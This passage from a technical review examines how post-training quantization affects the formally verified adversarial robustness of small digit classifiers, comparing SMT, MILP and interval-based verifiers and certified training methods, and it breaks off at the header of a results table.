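### Turning the arithmetic into a formula

Giacobbe and colleagues check an image by having a solver search for a counterexample. They give the solver a formula with three conditions: the input lies within ε of the image, the network's arithmetic produces the outputs from that input, and some wrong class has the highest score. Any input that satisfies all three is an attack.

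The solver works in the theory of bit-vectors, in which every variable is a string of bits of fixed length and the operations are those of a processor, such as addition, multiplication, comparison and shifting. Each neuron contributes three variables, for the sum, the rescaled sum with the bias, and the clamped output:

$$x''_i = \sum_j \bar w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad x'_i = \bar b_i + \text{shift}(x''_i, F), \qquad x_i = \text{clamp}(x'_i;\ 0,\ 2^F N).$$

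The product of two $B$-bit numbers needs $2B$ bits, and adding $k$ such products needs about $\log_2 k$ more. An 8-bit neuron that takes all 784 pixels of a digit image as input therefore needs 26 bits to store its sum.

Those long sums were the main obstacle. A processor adds the products one at a time to a running total, so a direct translation gives a chain of additions, each depending on the one before. For 784 products, the chain is 783 additions deep. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half, split each half again, and so on, which gives a balanced tree about 10 levels deep. The tree has the same number of additions and gives the same result, because the order of integer additions doesn't matter.

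The balanced tree made the experiment feasible. With the chain, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits and ran out of time on every image at higher bit-widths. With the tree, it took 18 minutes at 6 bits and could handle all five networks. Three other solvers (Z3, CVC4 and Yices2) exceeded the 16-hour limit or ran out of memory at 6 bits with either version.

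*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) also found balanced sums crucial when it verified the C code of small fixed-point networks. Compilers have used the technique for decades. The solvers ranked differently on those smaller problems, however, with Yices considerably faster than Boolector, in some cases by two orders of magnitude. The failure of three solvers on the digit classifier may therefore be due as much to the particular encoding and network size as to the solvers themselves.

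### The classifier and its five copies

The classifier had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, which Giacobbe and colleagues count together as 890 neurons. They trained the network in floating point to a standard accuracy of 94.7%, then rounded it to between 2 and 6 fractional bits. Each version had 4 more bits for the sign and the whole part, for a total of 6 to 10. The input always kept its original 8 bits.

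An 8-bit network of this kind has a step of 1/16 in every layer. At 6 bits the step is 1/4, so rounding to the nearest grid point turns every weight between -1/8 and 1/8 into zero. Giacobbe and colleagues don't mention adjusting the weights before rounding, which many PTQ pipelines do. This probably helps explain why their network lost accuracy at 8 bits while Duncan and colleagues' networks lost almost none.

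They tested the first 300 images of the MNIST test set. For the first 200 they allowed every pixel to change by one grey level out of 255, and for the other 100 by two. The verifier for the original was Reluplex, a complete method for networks in real arithmetic. It accepts only ordinary ReLU neurons, whereas this network's activations have an upper limit of 7. Two ReLUs in a row can reproduce the limit, since

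$$\min(\max(y, 0), N) = \text{ReLU}\big(N - \text{ReLU}(N - y)\big).$$

The formula printed in the paper omits the outer $N$, which would make every neuron output zero. The results show that the omission is only a misprint.

At least one verification run timed out for each of 56 images, which left 244 with an answer for every network. These 244 probably understate the harm from rounding, because solvers tend to take longer on images near a decision boundary, where rounding is also most likely to matter.

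### How often the two answers disagreed

The next table groups the 244 images by the four possible outcomes. The percentages come from Giacobbe and colleagues, and the image counts in brackets are calculated from them.

| Bits | Robust in both | Lost: robust in real arithmetic, attackable when quantized | Gained: attackable in real arithmetic, robust when quantized | Robust in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
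| 6 | 66.4% (162) | 25.0% (61) | 3.3% (8) | 5.3% (13) |
| 7 | 84.8% (207) | 6.6% (16) | 1.6% (4) | 7.0% (17) |
| 8 | 88.5% (216) | 2.9% (7) | 0.4% (1) | 8.2% (20) |
| 9 | 91.0% (222) | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% (1) | 8.2% (20) |
| 10 | 91.0% (222) | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% (1) | 8.2% (20) |

Reluplex proved the original network robust at 223 images. The quantized network was also robust at 72.6% of those images with 6 bits, 92.8% with 7, 96.9% with 8, and 99.6% with 9 and 10. The 8-bit share is below the 98.6% to 99.7% that Duncan and colleagues obtained by replaying images, although the networks, distances and quantization schemes all differ.

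Losses clearly outnumbered gains at 6 and 7 bits. If a change were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time. The 8-bit split of 7 to 1 is weaker evidence, because a split that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. At 9 and 10 bits, one image changed in each direction, so the robust share equaled the original network's.

Some of the gains may come from a difference in which images are searched. Reluplex works with real numbers, so it can find an image that fools the original network with pixels that lie between two grey levels. The quantized network accepts only whole grey levels, so the same region contains fewer images that could fool it.

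Giacobbe and colleagues also took the attacks that Reluplex found on the original network and tried them on the quantized copies. Among images where both networks were vulnerable, the attack failed on the copy for 1 of 13 images at 6 bits (8%), 1 of 17 at 7 bits (6%), 2 of 20 at 8 bits (10%), and 4 of 20 at both 9 and 10 bits (20%). They conclude that attacks must be more precisely targeted at higher precision. These counts are too small to be more than thin evidence, and it would be odd if attacks transferred worst to the copies most like the original.

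### How many of the losses are ordinary errors?

The published results must have counted misclassified images as "attackable" even without a perturbation. This departs from the paper's formal definition of robustness, which compares the class of the perturbed image with the class that the network gave the original image, whether or not that class was right. The 6-bit network misclassified 65 of the 244 images. A change of one or two grey levels rarely altered a right answer and would rarely alter a wrong one, so under the formal definition most of the 65 would have counted as robust, and the robust share would have been well over 90%. The published share was 69.7%. The follow-up paper, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, explicitly defines robustness using the label that a person gave the image.

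What Giacobbe and colleagues call robust accuracy is therefore certified accuracy from a complete verifier. It can be set beside standard accuracy on the same 244 images:

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of standard | Correct but attackable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 73.4% (179) | 69.7% (170) | 95.0% | 9 images |
| 7-bit | 91.8% (224) | 86.5% (211) | 94.2% | 13 images |
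| 8-bit | 92.2% (225) | 88.9% (217) | 96.4% | 8 images |
| 9-bit | 94.3% (230) | 91.4% (223) | 97.0% | 7 images |
| 10-bit | 95.5% (233) | 91.4% (223) | 95.7% | 10 images |
| Full precision | 94.7% (231) | 91.4% (223) | 96.5% | 8 images |

Robust accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points between full precision and 6 bits, but its ratio to standard accuracy stayed between about 94% and 97%. This suggests that most of the loss in robust accuracy at low bit-widths came from the loss in standard accuracy, though Giacobbe and colleagues don't draw that inference themselves. Compared with the full-precision network, the 6-bit network classified 53 fewer images robustly and 52 fewer correctly. At 8 bits, both counts fell by 6. The 7-bit network is a partial exception, with 12 fewer images classified robustly but only 7 fewer classified correctly.

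Even without an attack, the same counts imply that the 6-bit network misclassified at least 52 of the 61 images at which the proof for the original no longer held. Running the quantized network once on each unperturbed image would have revealed these failures without a verifier. At most 9 of the 61 can be hidden failures, where the network classified the image correctly and an attack then changed the result.

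Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that acceptable robustness takes more bits than standard accuracy suggests, because standard accuracy passed 90% at 7 bits and robust accuracy only at 9. This is correct for a 90% threshold, but robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, so it can never reach a given threshold at fewer bits. With a threshold of 92%, even the full-precision network would pass on standard accuracy and fail on robust accuracy. They also describe the gap between the two measures as fluctuating between 3 and 4 percentage points, but in their results it ranges from 2.9 at 9 bits to 5.3 at 7.

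The differences in the gap are too small to interpret with any confidence. In *Learning Verifiable Representations*, a doctoral thesis that revises the study, Lechner (2022) adds standard errors of 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points to the accuracies and warns that results from one network and 244 images may be highly uncertain.

### When accuracy hides the damage

The inference depends heavily on the size of the perturbations. As ε approaches zero, robust accuracy approaches standard accuracy by definition. One or two grey levels are close to zero, whereas the early mixed-integer study of MNIST used ε = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. In Giacobbe and colleagues' experiment, only 8 of the 231 images that the original network classified correctly were attackable, which left little room for quantization to damage robustness separately from accuracy.

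A test with larger perturbations suggests the opposite. *QEBVerif* (2022) applied PTQ to a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Standard accuracy hardly changed, from 96.92% in full precision to 96.77% at 8 bits and 96.38% at 4. An exact verifier then checked both quantized versions on 30 test images, at distances of 3, 5 and 7 grey levels. As the distance grew, the 8-bit network stayed consistently robust, but the 4-bit network became less and less robust, even though its accuracy was only 0.39 percentage points lower.

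The 4-bit network's weights have the same step size, 1/8, as those in Giacobbe and colleagues' 7-bit network, because 3 of the 4 bits are used for the fractional part. Its activations are coarser, with a step of 1/4. *QEBVerif* suggests that at low precision a small perturbation can push hidden neurons over a rounding threshold, and the network then magnifies the change. A larger ε would do more harm because it would bring more neurons within reach of a threshold. The results show that the ratio between robust and standard accuracy isn't fixed, but thirty images and one network are too few to establish the explanation.

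Giacobbe and colleagues found another property that deteriorated while accuracy held steady. They trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores from personal details and asked how far the prediction could change if only the student's gender did. They put two copies of the network into one formula, gave them students who differed only in gender, and raised the permitted difference between the predictions until the solver proved that no pair exceeded it. The largest difference was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8, 17 at 7 and 22 at 6. The mean prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout. This network had quantization-aware training (QAT), so the result is not direct evidence about PTQ, but it shows that a worst case can worsen while the average barely changes.

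### Different images at different bit-widths

The totals also don't show that the set of robust images changes with bit width. Giacobbe and colleagues report that some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, and that others were attackable at 7 bits but robust at 8. The first group is direct evidence that non-monotonic robustness occurs in a trained classifier as well as in a constructed example.

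The outcome counts give a minimum size for that group. Four images that were attackable in the original were robust at 7 bits. Only one image attackable in the original was robust at 9 bits, so at least three of the four became attackable again. Eight such images were robust at 6 bits and only one at 8, so at least seven became attackable again with two extra bits. A proof at a lower bit-width therefore can't be treated as a conservative substitute for one at a higher bit-width. The 6-bit network is still not a better choice, since it lost robustness on 61 other images.

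### What a gradient attack missed

Giacobbe and colleagues also attacked the quantized networks with the iterative fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation than exact verification and follows the slope of the network's error much as projected gradient descent does. The exact results showed how many vulnerable images the attack missed: 1.2% of all 244 images at 6 bits, 1.6% at 7, 0.8% at 8 and 9, and none at 10 bits or full precision.

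Most of the vulnerable images needed no attack, because the network already misclassified them. If the method missed none of those, all its failures were among the images that were classified correctly but could be attacked. It then missed 3 of 9 such images at 6 bits, 4 of 13 at 7, 2 of 8 at 8, 2 of 7 at 9 and 0 of 10 at 10. That is between a quarter and a third at every width below 10 bits. This is probably because rounding turns the network's output into steps, so the slope poorly predicts the effect of a small change to the input. The same weakness would affect any experiment that tests low-precision networks only with gradient attacks.

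### The cost of an exact answer

Exact verification was slow. The median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to 1 hour 29 minutes at 7, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8, 5 hours 34 minutes at 9 and 8 hours 58 minutes at 10. Giacobbe and colleagues describe this as a rough doubling with each bit, although the first extra bit multiplied the time by almost five and the last two by about 1.5 and 1.6. Times also varied between images, and Lechner reports that the middle 80% took about 8 to 13 hours at 10 bits. At the 10-bit average of nearly 10 hours, checking all 244 images takes about a week on a 14-core processor running 14 solvers at once. Later exact verifiers are roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster, but their published tests on digits mostly used networks from quantization-aware training (QAT).

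Giacobbe and colleagues tested their method on a convolutional digit classifier with 2,238 neurons and 98.56% standard accuracy. At 6 bits, they proved it robust on 99% of the images they tested, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, their method timed out on every image. The smaller network was robust on only 69.7% of images at 6 bits, which suggests that robustness at 6 bits depends on the network being quantized. But Reluplex failed on the full-precision version of the larger network because of numerical instability, so that network's robustness before quantization is unknown.

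## Whether a failed proof means a weaker network or a harder proof

Giacobbe and colleagues could tell a vulnerable network from an unproved one because they had complete verifiers for both versions of their classifier. With an incomplete verifier, a drop in proofs after quantization could mean either a weaker network or a harder proof. This ambiguity arises in *Robustness Verification and the effect of Post Training Quantization*, a tutorial from Eclipse Aidge, an open-source toolkit for running neural networks on small devices. The tutorial compares two digit classifiers before and after 8-bit PTQ.

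### Fewer proofs and fewer counterexamples

Both classifiers have four layers of 100 neurons. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained to keep interval bounds tight, with perturbations that grew to 4/256 of the brightness range. Each classified 98.96% of the test images correctly.

Eclipse Aidge first used plain intervals, computed layer by layer as in the toy network earlier. At ε = 4/256, this method proved robustness for about 95% of the images on the robustly trained network and for none on the ordinary one. Eclipse Aidge then used PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, with bounds called zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. In the toy network, the second hidden neuron's interval from 0 to 0.05 becomes 0.025 + 0.025e, where e is one of these unknowns. Both class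 scores contain this term, so the verifier can cancel it, which plain intervals don't allow.

With zonotopes, the share of proofs for the ordinary network rose from zero to more than a quarter. The table gives PyRAT's results for all four networks. The counts in brackets are based on the 192 test images that the code keeps.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unknown |
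|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full precision | 98.96% | 28.65% (55) | 28.65% (55) | 42.70% (82) |
| Ordinary, 8-bit | 98.44% | 0% (0) | 2.08% (4) | 97.92% (188) |
| Robustly trained, full precision | 98.96% | 95.83% (184) | 3.12% (6) | 1.04% (2) |
| Robustly trained, 8-bit | 98.96% | 85.94% (165) | 1.04% (2) | 13.02% (25) |

After quantization, PyRAT found fewer counterexamples, and the number of unknowns rose sharply. If quantization had simply weakened the networks, PyRAT should have found more counterexamples. Eclipse Aidge concludes that quantization makes networks harder to verify, and that the robustly trained network keeps almost all its robustness.

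### The 8-bit networks faced twice the perturbation

A flaw in the code weakens the first of these conclusions. The code prepares images for the quantized networks by multiplying each pixel by 127 and rounding, so brightness runs from 0 to 127. But it multiplies the perturbation by 256, which turns 4/256 into 4 instead of about 2. The quantized networks were therefore tested against changes of 4/127 of the brightness range, about twice the change used for the original networks.

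The result for the robustly trained network still holds, and even improves slightly. A change of 4/256 moves a rounded pixel by at most two of the 127 steps, so a proof for four steps covers it. At the original distance, the 8-bit network is therefore provably robust on at least 165 of the 192 images. It lost at most 19 proofs to PTQ, and possibly none. However, the code switches on "fake" quantization, which normally means simulating the rounding in floating point, so the proofs may apply to a simulation rather than to the integer network itself.

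The rise in unknowns is much harder to interpret, because doubling the distance makes any network more vulnerable and any bounds looser, with or without rounding. There are no results for the full-precision networks at 4/127 to compare against, so we can't tell how much of the ordinary network's fall from 28.65% to zero came from quantization.

The fall in counterexamples is also odd, because the larger region contains every attack in the smaller one, so doubling the distance can't remove any. Either the ordinary 8-bit network resists nearly all the attacks that fooled its original, or PyRAT's search for attacks works badly on it. A poor search seems more likely, since in the experiments described earlier, attacks on full-precision networks usually fooled the 8-bit copies too, except when they barely crossed the decision boundary. Running the 55 known counterexamples through the 8-bit network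 would have taken seconds and helped to settle the question. The robustly trained 8-bit network misclassified two images and had counterexamples for two, so the search may have found only the images that network already got wrong.

### Why a staircase is harder to bound

Apart from the tutorial, there is good reason to expect rounding to make proofs harder, because the graph of an 8-bit ReLU is a staircase of up to 256 flat steps instead of two straight pieces.

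Quantization multiplies the cases a complete verifier may have to consider. The $2^{100}$ patterns of 100 ordinary ReLU neurons can become as many as $2^{800}$. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* gives this as the reason that methods based on linear programming, which work well for ordinary ReLU networks, become extremely inefficient for quantized ones.

Incomplete verifiers have a different difficulty because rounding is not linear, so a zonotope can't represent it exactly. A simple verifier can replace each rounded value with the unrounded one plus a new unknown of up to half a step. These new unknowns are independent, so they don't cancel as the shared ones do. If a neuron adds up 100 rounded values, each with a weight of 0.1, the bound has to allow for the worst case, where the errors total 5 steps. If the errors were random, the total would typically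 be about 0.3 of a step. The network may be robust even though the bound is far too wide to prove it, and the excess width grows from layer to layer.

This problem affects plain intervals less at any single neuron, because the verifier can round the two endpoints to get the exact range. Just as in full precision, though, intervals don't track how the neurons' values depend on each other.

### The worst case for ordinary robustness

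Complexity theory allows a more general comparison. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check evidence for a positive answer, which here is a counterexample. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers think it is larger. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* proved that verifying quantized networks can be PSPACE-hard, which seemed to explain why the tools were so slow.

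The proof translates logical formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there is" into verification problems. It uses neurons with very long values, in which each bit stands for one case of the formula. With 20 "for every" variables, a neuron needs $2^{20}$ bits, or more than a million. The problem's description stays short only because it gives the bit-width as a number, which takes just seven digits here. The property to be proved also has to refer to individual bits of the output.

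Alsmann and colleagues show that verifying local robustness stays NP-complete because the property doesn't refer to individual bits. They also show that bit-level properties alone don't cause the extra hardness, since verifying them is NP-complete too if the network is given already quantized, with its weights written out at their final bit-width. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a counterexample by running the quantized network on it.

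The technical report attributes the additional hardness to the quantized networks, because checking the bit-level properties alone is only NP-complete. For ordinary robustness of an 8-bit classifier, though, the relevant result is from Alsmann and colleagues, who conclude that tools for quantized networks need no asymptotic overhead compared with existing ones. Even so, one NP-complete problem can take a second and another of the same size a week, so finding the practical difference requires measurements.

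### Removing branches from the bit-vector formula

The first complete verifier for these networks needed hours per image. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* keeps its bit-vector formula but simplifies it before the solver starts. Interval bounds show which neurons can't reach zero or their upper limit, and the verifier deletes the branches for those cases. The same bounds show how many bits each sum needs, so the verifier drops the rest. A third simplification reuses multiplications. If the formula already contains 3x, for example, the verifier gets 6x by shifting 3x one bit to the left.

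The test network was a 6-bit digit classifier trained with quantization-aware training (QAT). With the original formula and a newer solver, the verifier settled 92 of 99 images at a distance of one grey level, 20 of 99 at two, 2 of 96 at three and 1 of 97 at four. With the simplified formula, it settled 99, 94, 71 and 54 at the same distances. The median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Each median covers only the images that version solved, so the 5-second median includes many harder problems.

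Almost all the improvement came from the interval bounds and branch deletion. With everything switched on, the verifier solved 318 of the 391 problems. It solved 88 without branch deletion and 107 without the interval bounds. It still solved 315 without the shorter sums and 316 without the shared multiplications. This supports the idea that exact verification is slow because of the number of possible branches.

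The size of the test network is uncertain. The technical report describes two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, but *QVIP*, which reused the published network, lists only the layer of 64. The difference matters because *QVIP* also ran the 2021 verifier on a 6-bit network with both layers. Within two hours per image, the verifier settled 42% of the problems at one grey level, 6% at two and none at three or four.

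### One variable for each step

*QVIP* replaced the bit-vector formula with an integer linear program, which consists of linear inequalities over whole numbers. It gives each step of a neuron's staircase a variable $v_i$ that is 1 if the neuron is on that step and 0 otherwise. If $z$ is the neuron's sum before rounding, $y$ is its output, and every sum from $l_i$ up to $u_i$ rounds to $t_i$, then four constraints describe the neuron exactly:

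$$\sum_i v_i = 1, \qquad y = \sum_i t_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i l_i v_i \le z, \qquad z < \sum_i u_i v_i.$$

A 6-bit neuron starts with 64 of these variables, but interval bounds remove most of them. In the paper's example, a neuron computes $(9x_1 - 20x_2)/16$, where $x_1$ lies between 6 and 14 and $x_2$ between 0 and 6. The result is at most 7.875, which rounds to 8, and negative results become 0. The output must therefore be an integer from 0 to 8, so nine variables are enough.

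*QVIP*, running on a single processor thread, solved 98% of the problems on the 6-bit network with two hidden layers when pixels could change by up to one grey level, 86% at two levels, 44% at three and 20% at four. It was typically about a hundred times faster than the 2021 verifier on problems that both could solve.

The experiment then varied the bit-width. All the networks were trained with QAT and had MNIST accuracies between 96.8% and 97.6%. For networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, the next table gives the share of problems that *QVIP* settled, by finding either a proof or a counterexample, within two hours on 28 threads.

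| Bits | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 44.9% | 26% | 32.7% | 75% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 24.5% | 4% | 10.2% | 29.8% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number of steps in each neuron does not by itself determine how hard a network is to verify. At ε = 6, the verifier took half a second on average for the 8-bit network but failed on 48 of 50 images for the 6-bit one, whose neurons have a quarter as many steps. *QVIP* suggests that difficulty depends on how close the tested distance is to the largest distance at which the network is still robust. Well below that limit, safety is easy to prove, and well above it, an attack is usually easy to find. The networks with more bits were also more robust, so most of the tested distances were well below their limits.

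In these experiments, the networks with fewer bits were both weaker and harder to verify. A high share of unknowns can mean that many inputs lie close to the limit of their robustness, so it would be a mistake to attribute every unknown to the verifier.

*QVIP* also measured the largest safe distance directly, on networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. The average was 5 grey levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. But each average includes only the images for which the search finished, 59 of 100 at 4 bits and 68 at 6, so the two cover different sets of images. The networks were also trained separately at each bit-width. The results show that QAT at 6 bits can give a more robust network than QAT at 4, but they provide little evidence about the effect of rounding one trained network to both.

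### Rounding with two inequalities

Closer to PTQ is the work of Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They trained their digit networks in floating point and converted them to fixed point, with no retraining. Their encoding needs no separate variable for each step. To round a number $p$ down to an integer $q$, they require

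$$p - c \le q \le p,$$

where $c$ is a constant just below 1. For example, shifting 55 two places to the right means dividing it by 4, which gives 13.75. With $c = 0.75$, $q$ must lie between 13 and 13.75, and 13 is the only integer there. The size of the program no longer depends on the bit-width, and Mistry and colleagues found that running times stayed fairly stable as they added bits.

The largest 8-bit digit networks tested had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. On one of them, the new verifier solved 92 of 100 problems within an hour each on a single thread, and all 100 on eight threads, in an average of 162 seconds. An older bit-vector tool timed out on all 100. But on 180 problems from the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the new verifier left 20 unsolved even with eight threads, while the bit-vector tool left only 5.

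Some of this speed may come from a coarse input. Giacobbe and colleagues kept all 256 grey levels, but Mistry and colleagues round the pixels to the network's grid. With four fractional bits, the grid step is 1/16 of the brightness range. They note that this can't represent a perturbation of 0.05, so they used a step of 1/32 for the network that needed one. Each pixel then has at most five possible values within the region, compared with about 26 on the full scale. The proof is valid for a device that rounds its input the same way, but the solver has far fewer images to rule out.

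They also compared their method with the 2021 verifier on its own 6-bit networks. Their method solved all 800 problems, averaging under 6 seconds each, and they report 288 timeouts for the 2021 verifier. That figure is probably about twice what it should be. It equals 800 minus the 512 problems that the technical report lists as solved, but the verifier was run on only 655 problems and failed on 143, because the technical report excludes misclassified images and uses fewer images at the larger distances.

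Mistry and colleagues solved every problem within three minutes, which also conflicts with *QVIP*'s failure on one problem from these networks even after 24 hours. Perhaps their encoding is much better suited to that problem, or perhaps they represented the input differently and solved an easier one.

### Networks as PyTorch quantizes them

The other verifiers assume a simple fixed-point grid, but Huang and colleagues' verifier handles PyTorch's default post-training quantization (PTQ), including the calibrated scales and zero-points that engineers use. Their networks are therefore the closest match to PTQ in practice.

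Their tool starts with the method that needs the least computation, a short gradient attack on a copy of the network that computes the rounded values but treats each rounding step as having a slope of 1. If the attack fails, the tool computes bounds. If the bounds don't prove robustness, it passes the bounds to an integer linear program that can settle the question exactly. On a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, at a distance of 4, the integer program alone left 97 of 100 problems undecided after five minutes each. Adding the attack and the bounds reduced that to 15, and raising the limit to half an hour reduced it only to 11.

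The table gives the results with the half-hour limit. Each cell shows the percentages of images with a proof, a counterexample, and no answer. The distances are evidently in grey levels. Some rows add up to 98, presumably because the network misclassified two of the 100 images.

| 8-bit network | Standard accuracy | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 | 97.72% | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
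| Two hidden layers of 100 | 97.96% | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
| Three hidden layers of 100 | 97.89% | 93 / 3 / 4 | 45 / 6 / 49 | 12 / 18 / 70 | 0 / 46 / 54 |
| Two hidden layers of 512 | 98.33% | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 1 / 7 / 92 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| Convolutional, four channels | 95.36% | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 31 / 64 / 3 | 11 / 87 / 0 |

At ε = 8, the tool proved robustness for 16% of images on the network with layers of 512, by far the lowest share, and found counterexamples for only 2%. That network's real robustness could therefore be anywhere between 16% and 98%. The convolutional network has four times as many proofs at that distance, but its robustness can't exceed 65%, so the network with layers of 512 could well be more robust.

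The network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons is also a useful comparison for the tutorial's ordinary classifier, which is of similar size. A distance of 8 grey levels is almost exactly the 4/127 at which the tutorial's 8-bit networks were tested. At that distance, Huang and colleagues proved their network robust on 45% of the images, whereas PyRAT's zonotopes proved nothing for the tutorial's networks. The networks are not equivalent, since the tutorial's original network already had counterexamples for more than a quarter of its images at half that distance. Still, an ordinary network can keep a good deal of provable robustness after 8-bit PTQ, even when an incomplete verifier proves none of it.

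Huang and colleagues also compared four of the quantized networks with their originals. They report that the originals were more robust at small distances and the quantized networks at large ones. The result at large distances is doubtful because their measure of resistance to attack counts every undecided image as a success. They report that quantized networks have more undecided images, which raises these networks' scores whether or not the networks are robust.

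They also counted the images whose verdict changed after quantization, for three networks at four distances. Gains in robustness never outnumbered losses, and the net loss ranged from 0 to 11 out of about 100 images. The individual changes are hard to believe, though, because 8-bit rounding barely changes the weights. At ε = 8, the convolutional network lost robustness on 23 images and gained it on 19, almost exactly as if the verdicts on the original and quantized networks were unrelated. The two runs may have used different images. If so, even the net changes partly reflect the choice of images, and the safest reading is that 8-bit PTQ caused no dramatic loss in any of the three networks.

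A comparison in the same paper shows how much difficulty depends on the particular network. Huang and colleagues ran *QVIP* on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and at ε = 8 it timed out after five minutes on each of the 100 images. *QVIP*'s own evaluation used an 8-bit network of the same shape but with different weights and arithmetic, and there it solved every problem at distances up to 20, in under 4 seconds on average. Verification times for QAT networks may therefore be a poor guide to times for PTQ networks.

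### The original proof has a gap of its own

The proof for the full-precision network is also an imperfect reference point. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed floating-point program. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness.

One reason a proof may not hold for the deployed network is that the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating point, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can give 0 if the processor works from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. It gives 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds remain valid for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the device. If the order is unknown, or changes from run to run as it can on parallel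 hardware, the guarantee fails. Checking every possible order is impractical, and Szász and colleagues suspect that even finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

A quantized network avoids this problem because it adds integers, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification. However, *QVIP*, Mistry and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all rely on Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that calculates in floating point. Szász and colleagues warn that solvers of this kind may use heuristics that break soundness. Although the encodings are exact, a proof from one of these tools is only as reliable as the solver's handling of rounding errors. Bit-vector solvers don't have this weakness because they work directly on the bits, but they are slower on most of these problems.

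## Networks trained to be provably robust, then quantized

Certified training aims to make a network provably robust, whereas most of the networks described so far had ordinary training. Developers who need a guarantee are likely to use certified training, so it matters whether the provable robustness survives post-training quantization (PTQ). The evidence conflicts. The robustly trained Eclipse Aidge network kept nearly all its proofs at 8 bits, but Xu and Singh (2025) report in *Compression Aware Certified Training* that 8-bit rounding lowered the certified accuracy of larger certified networks by between 34 and 78 percentage points.

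### Putting the bounds into the loss

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct answers. In certified training, the loss also depends on bounds for a whole region around each training image. Gowal and colleagues use plain intervals for this. They store each interval as a midpoint $\mu$ and a radius $r$, which a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns into

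$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of weights without their signs. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of the interval. All this takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

At the last layer, the training program takes the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bound on every other score. These worst-case scores $\hat z$ enter the loss beside the ordinary scores $z$:

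$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y),$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\kappa$ sets the balance. In the toy network at the input (0.8, 0), the worst-case scores are 0.045 for the correct class and 0.06 for the other. Training would treat this as a misclassification, although the network is robust there. Gowal and colleagues avoid some of these false alarms by subtracting the scores before bounding them, so that shared terms cancel.

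Training starts with $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ and introduces the bounds gradually, because it is otherwise unstable. Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

Interval training lowers standard accuracy, though, because intervals widen quickly from layer to layer and a network can keep them narrow only by becoming less sensitive to its input in general. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, reduce this drop with SABR (small adversarial bounding regions). For each training image, SABR runs a gradient attack to find a point with high loss in the region of allowed perturbations, which has radius ε. It draws a box of radius λε around that point, moves the box inside the region if necessary, and computes the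 loss from interval bounds for the box only. With λ = 1 the box fills the region and SABR is ordinary interval training, while with λ = 0 it is training on attacks. Müller and colleagues chose values from 0.1 to 0.7.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% standard and 62.84% certified accuracy, against 66.84% and 52.85% for interval training. Because SABR trains on boxes smaller than the full perturbation region, its loss no longer bounds the worst case over that region, and any guarantee has to come from a precise verifier after training. As Müller and colleagues shrank the boxes, plain intervals soon certified far fewer inputs, while a branch-and-bound verifier at first certified more. *CTBench*, a more recent benchmark of certified training by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), also finds that cleverly reducing the regularization imposed by interval bounds is crucial, especially for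 large perturbations.

### A collapse at 8 bits

Xu and Singh mainly study CACTUS, their training method for preparing networks for compression, and use SABR as a baseline. They took SABR networks with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, rounded them to half precision (fp16, a 16-bit floating-point format) and to 8-bit integers (int8) with no preparation, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the rounded networks. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

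| Data set and ε | Full precision | fp16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
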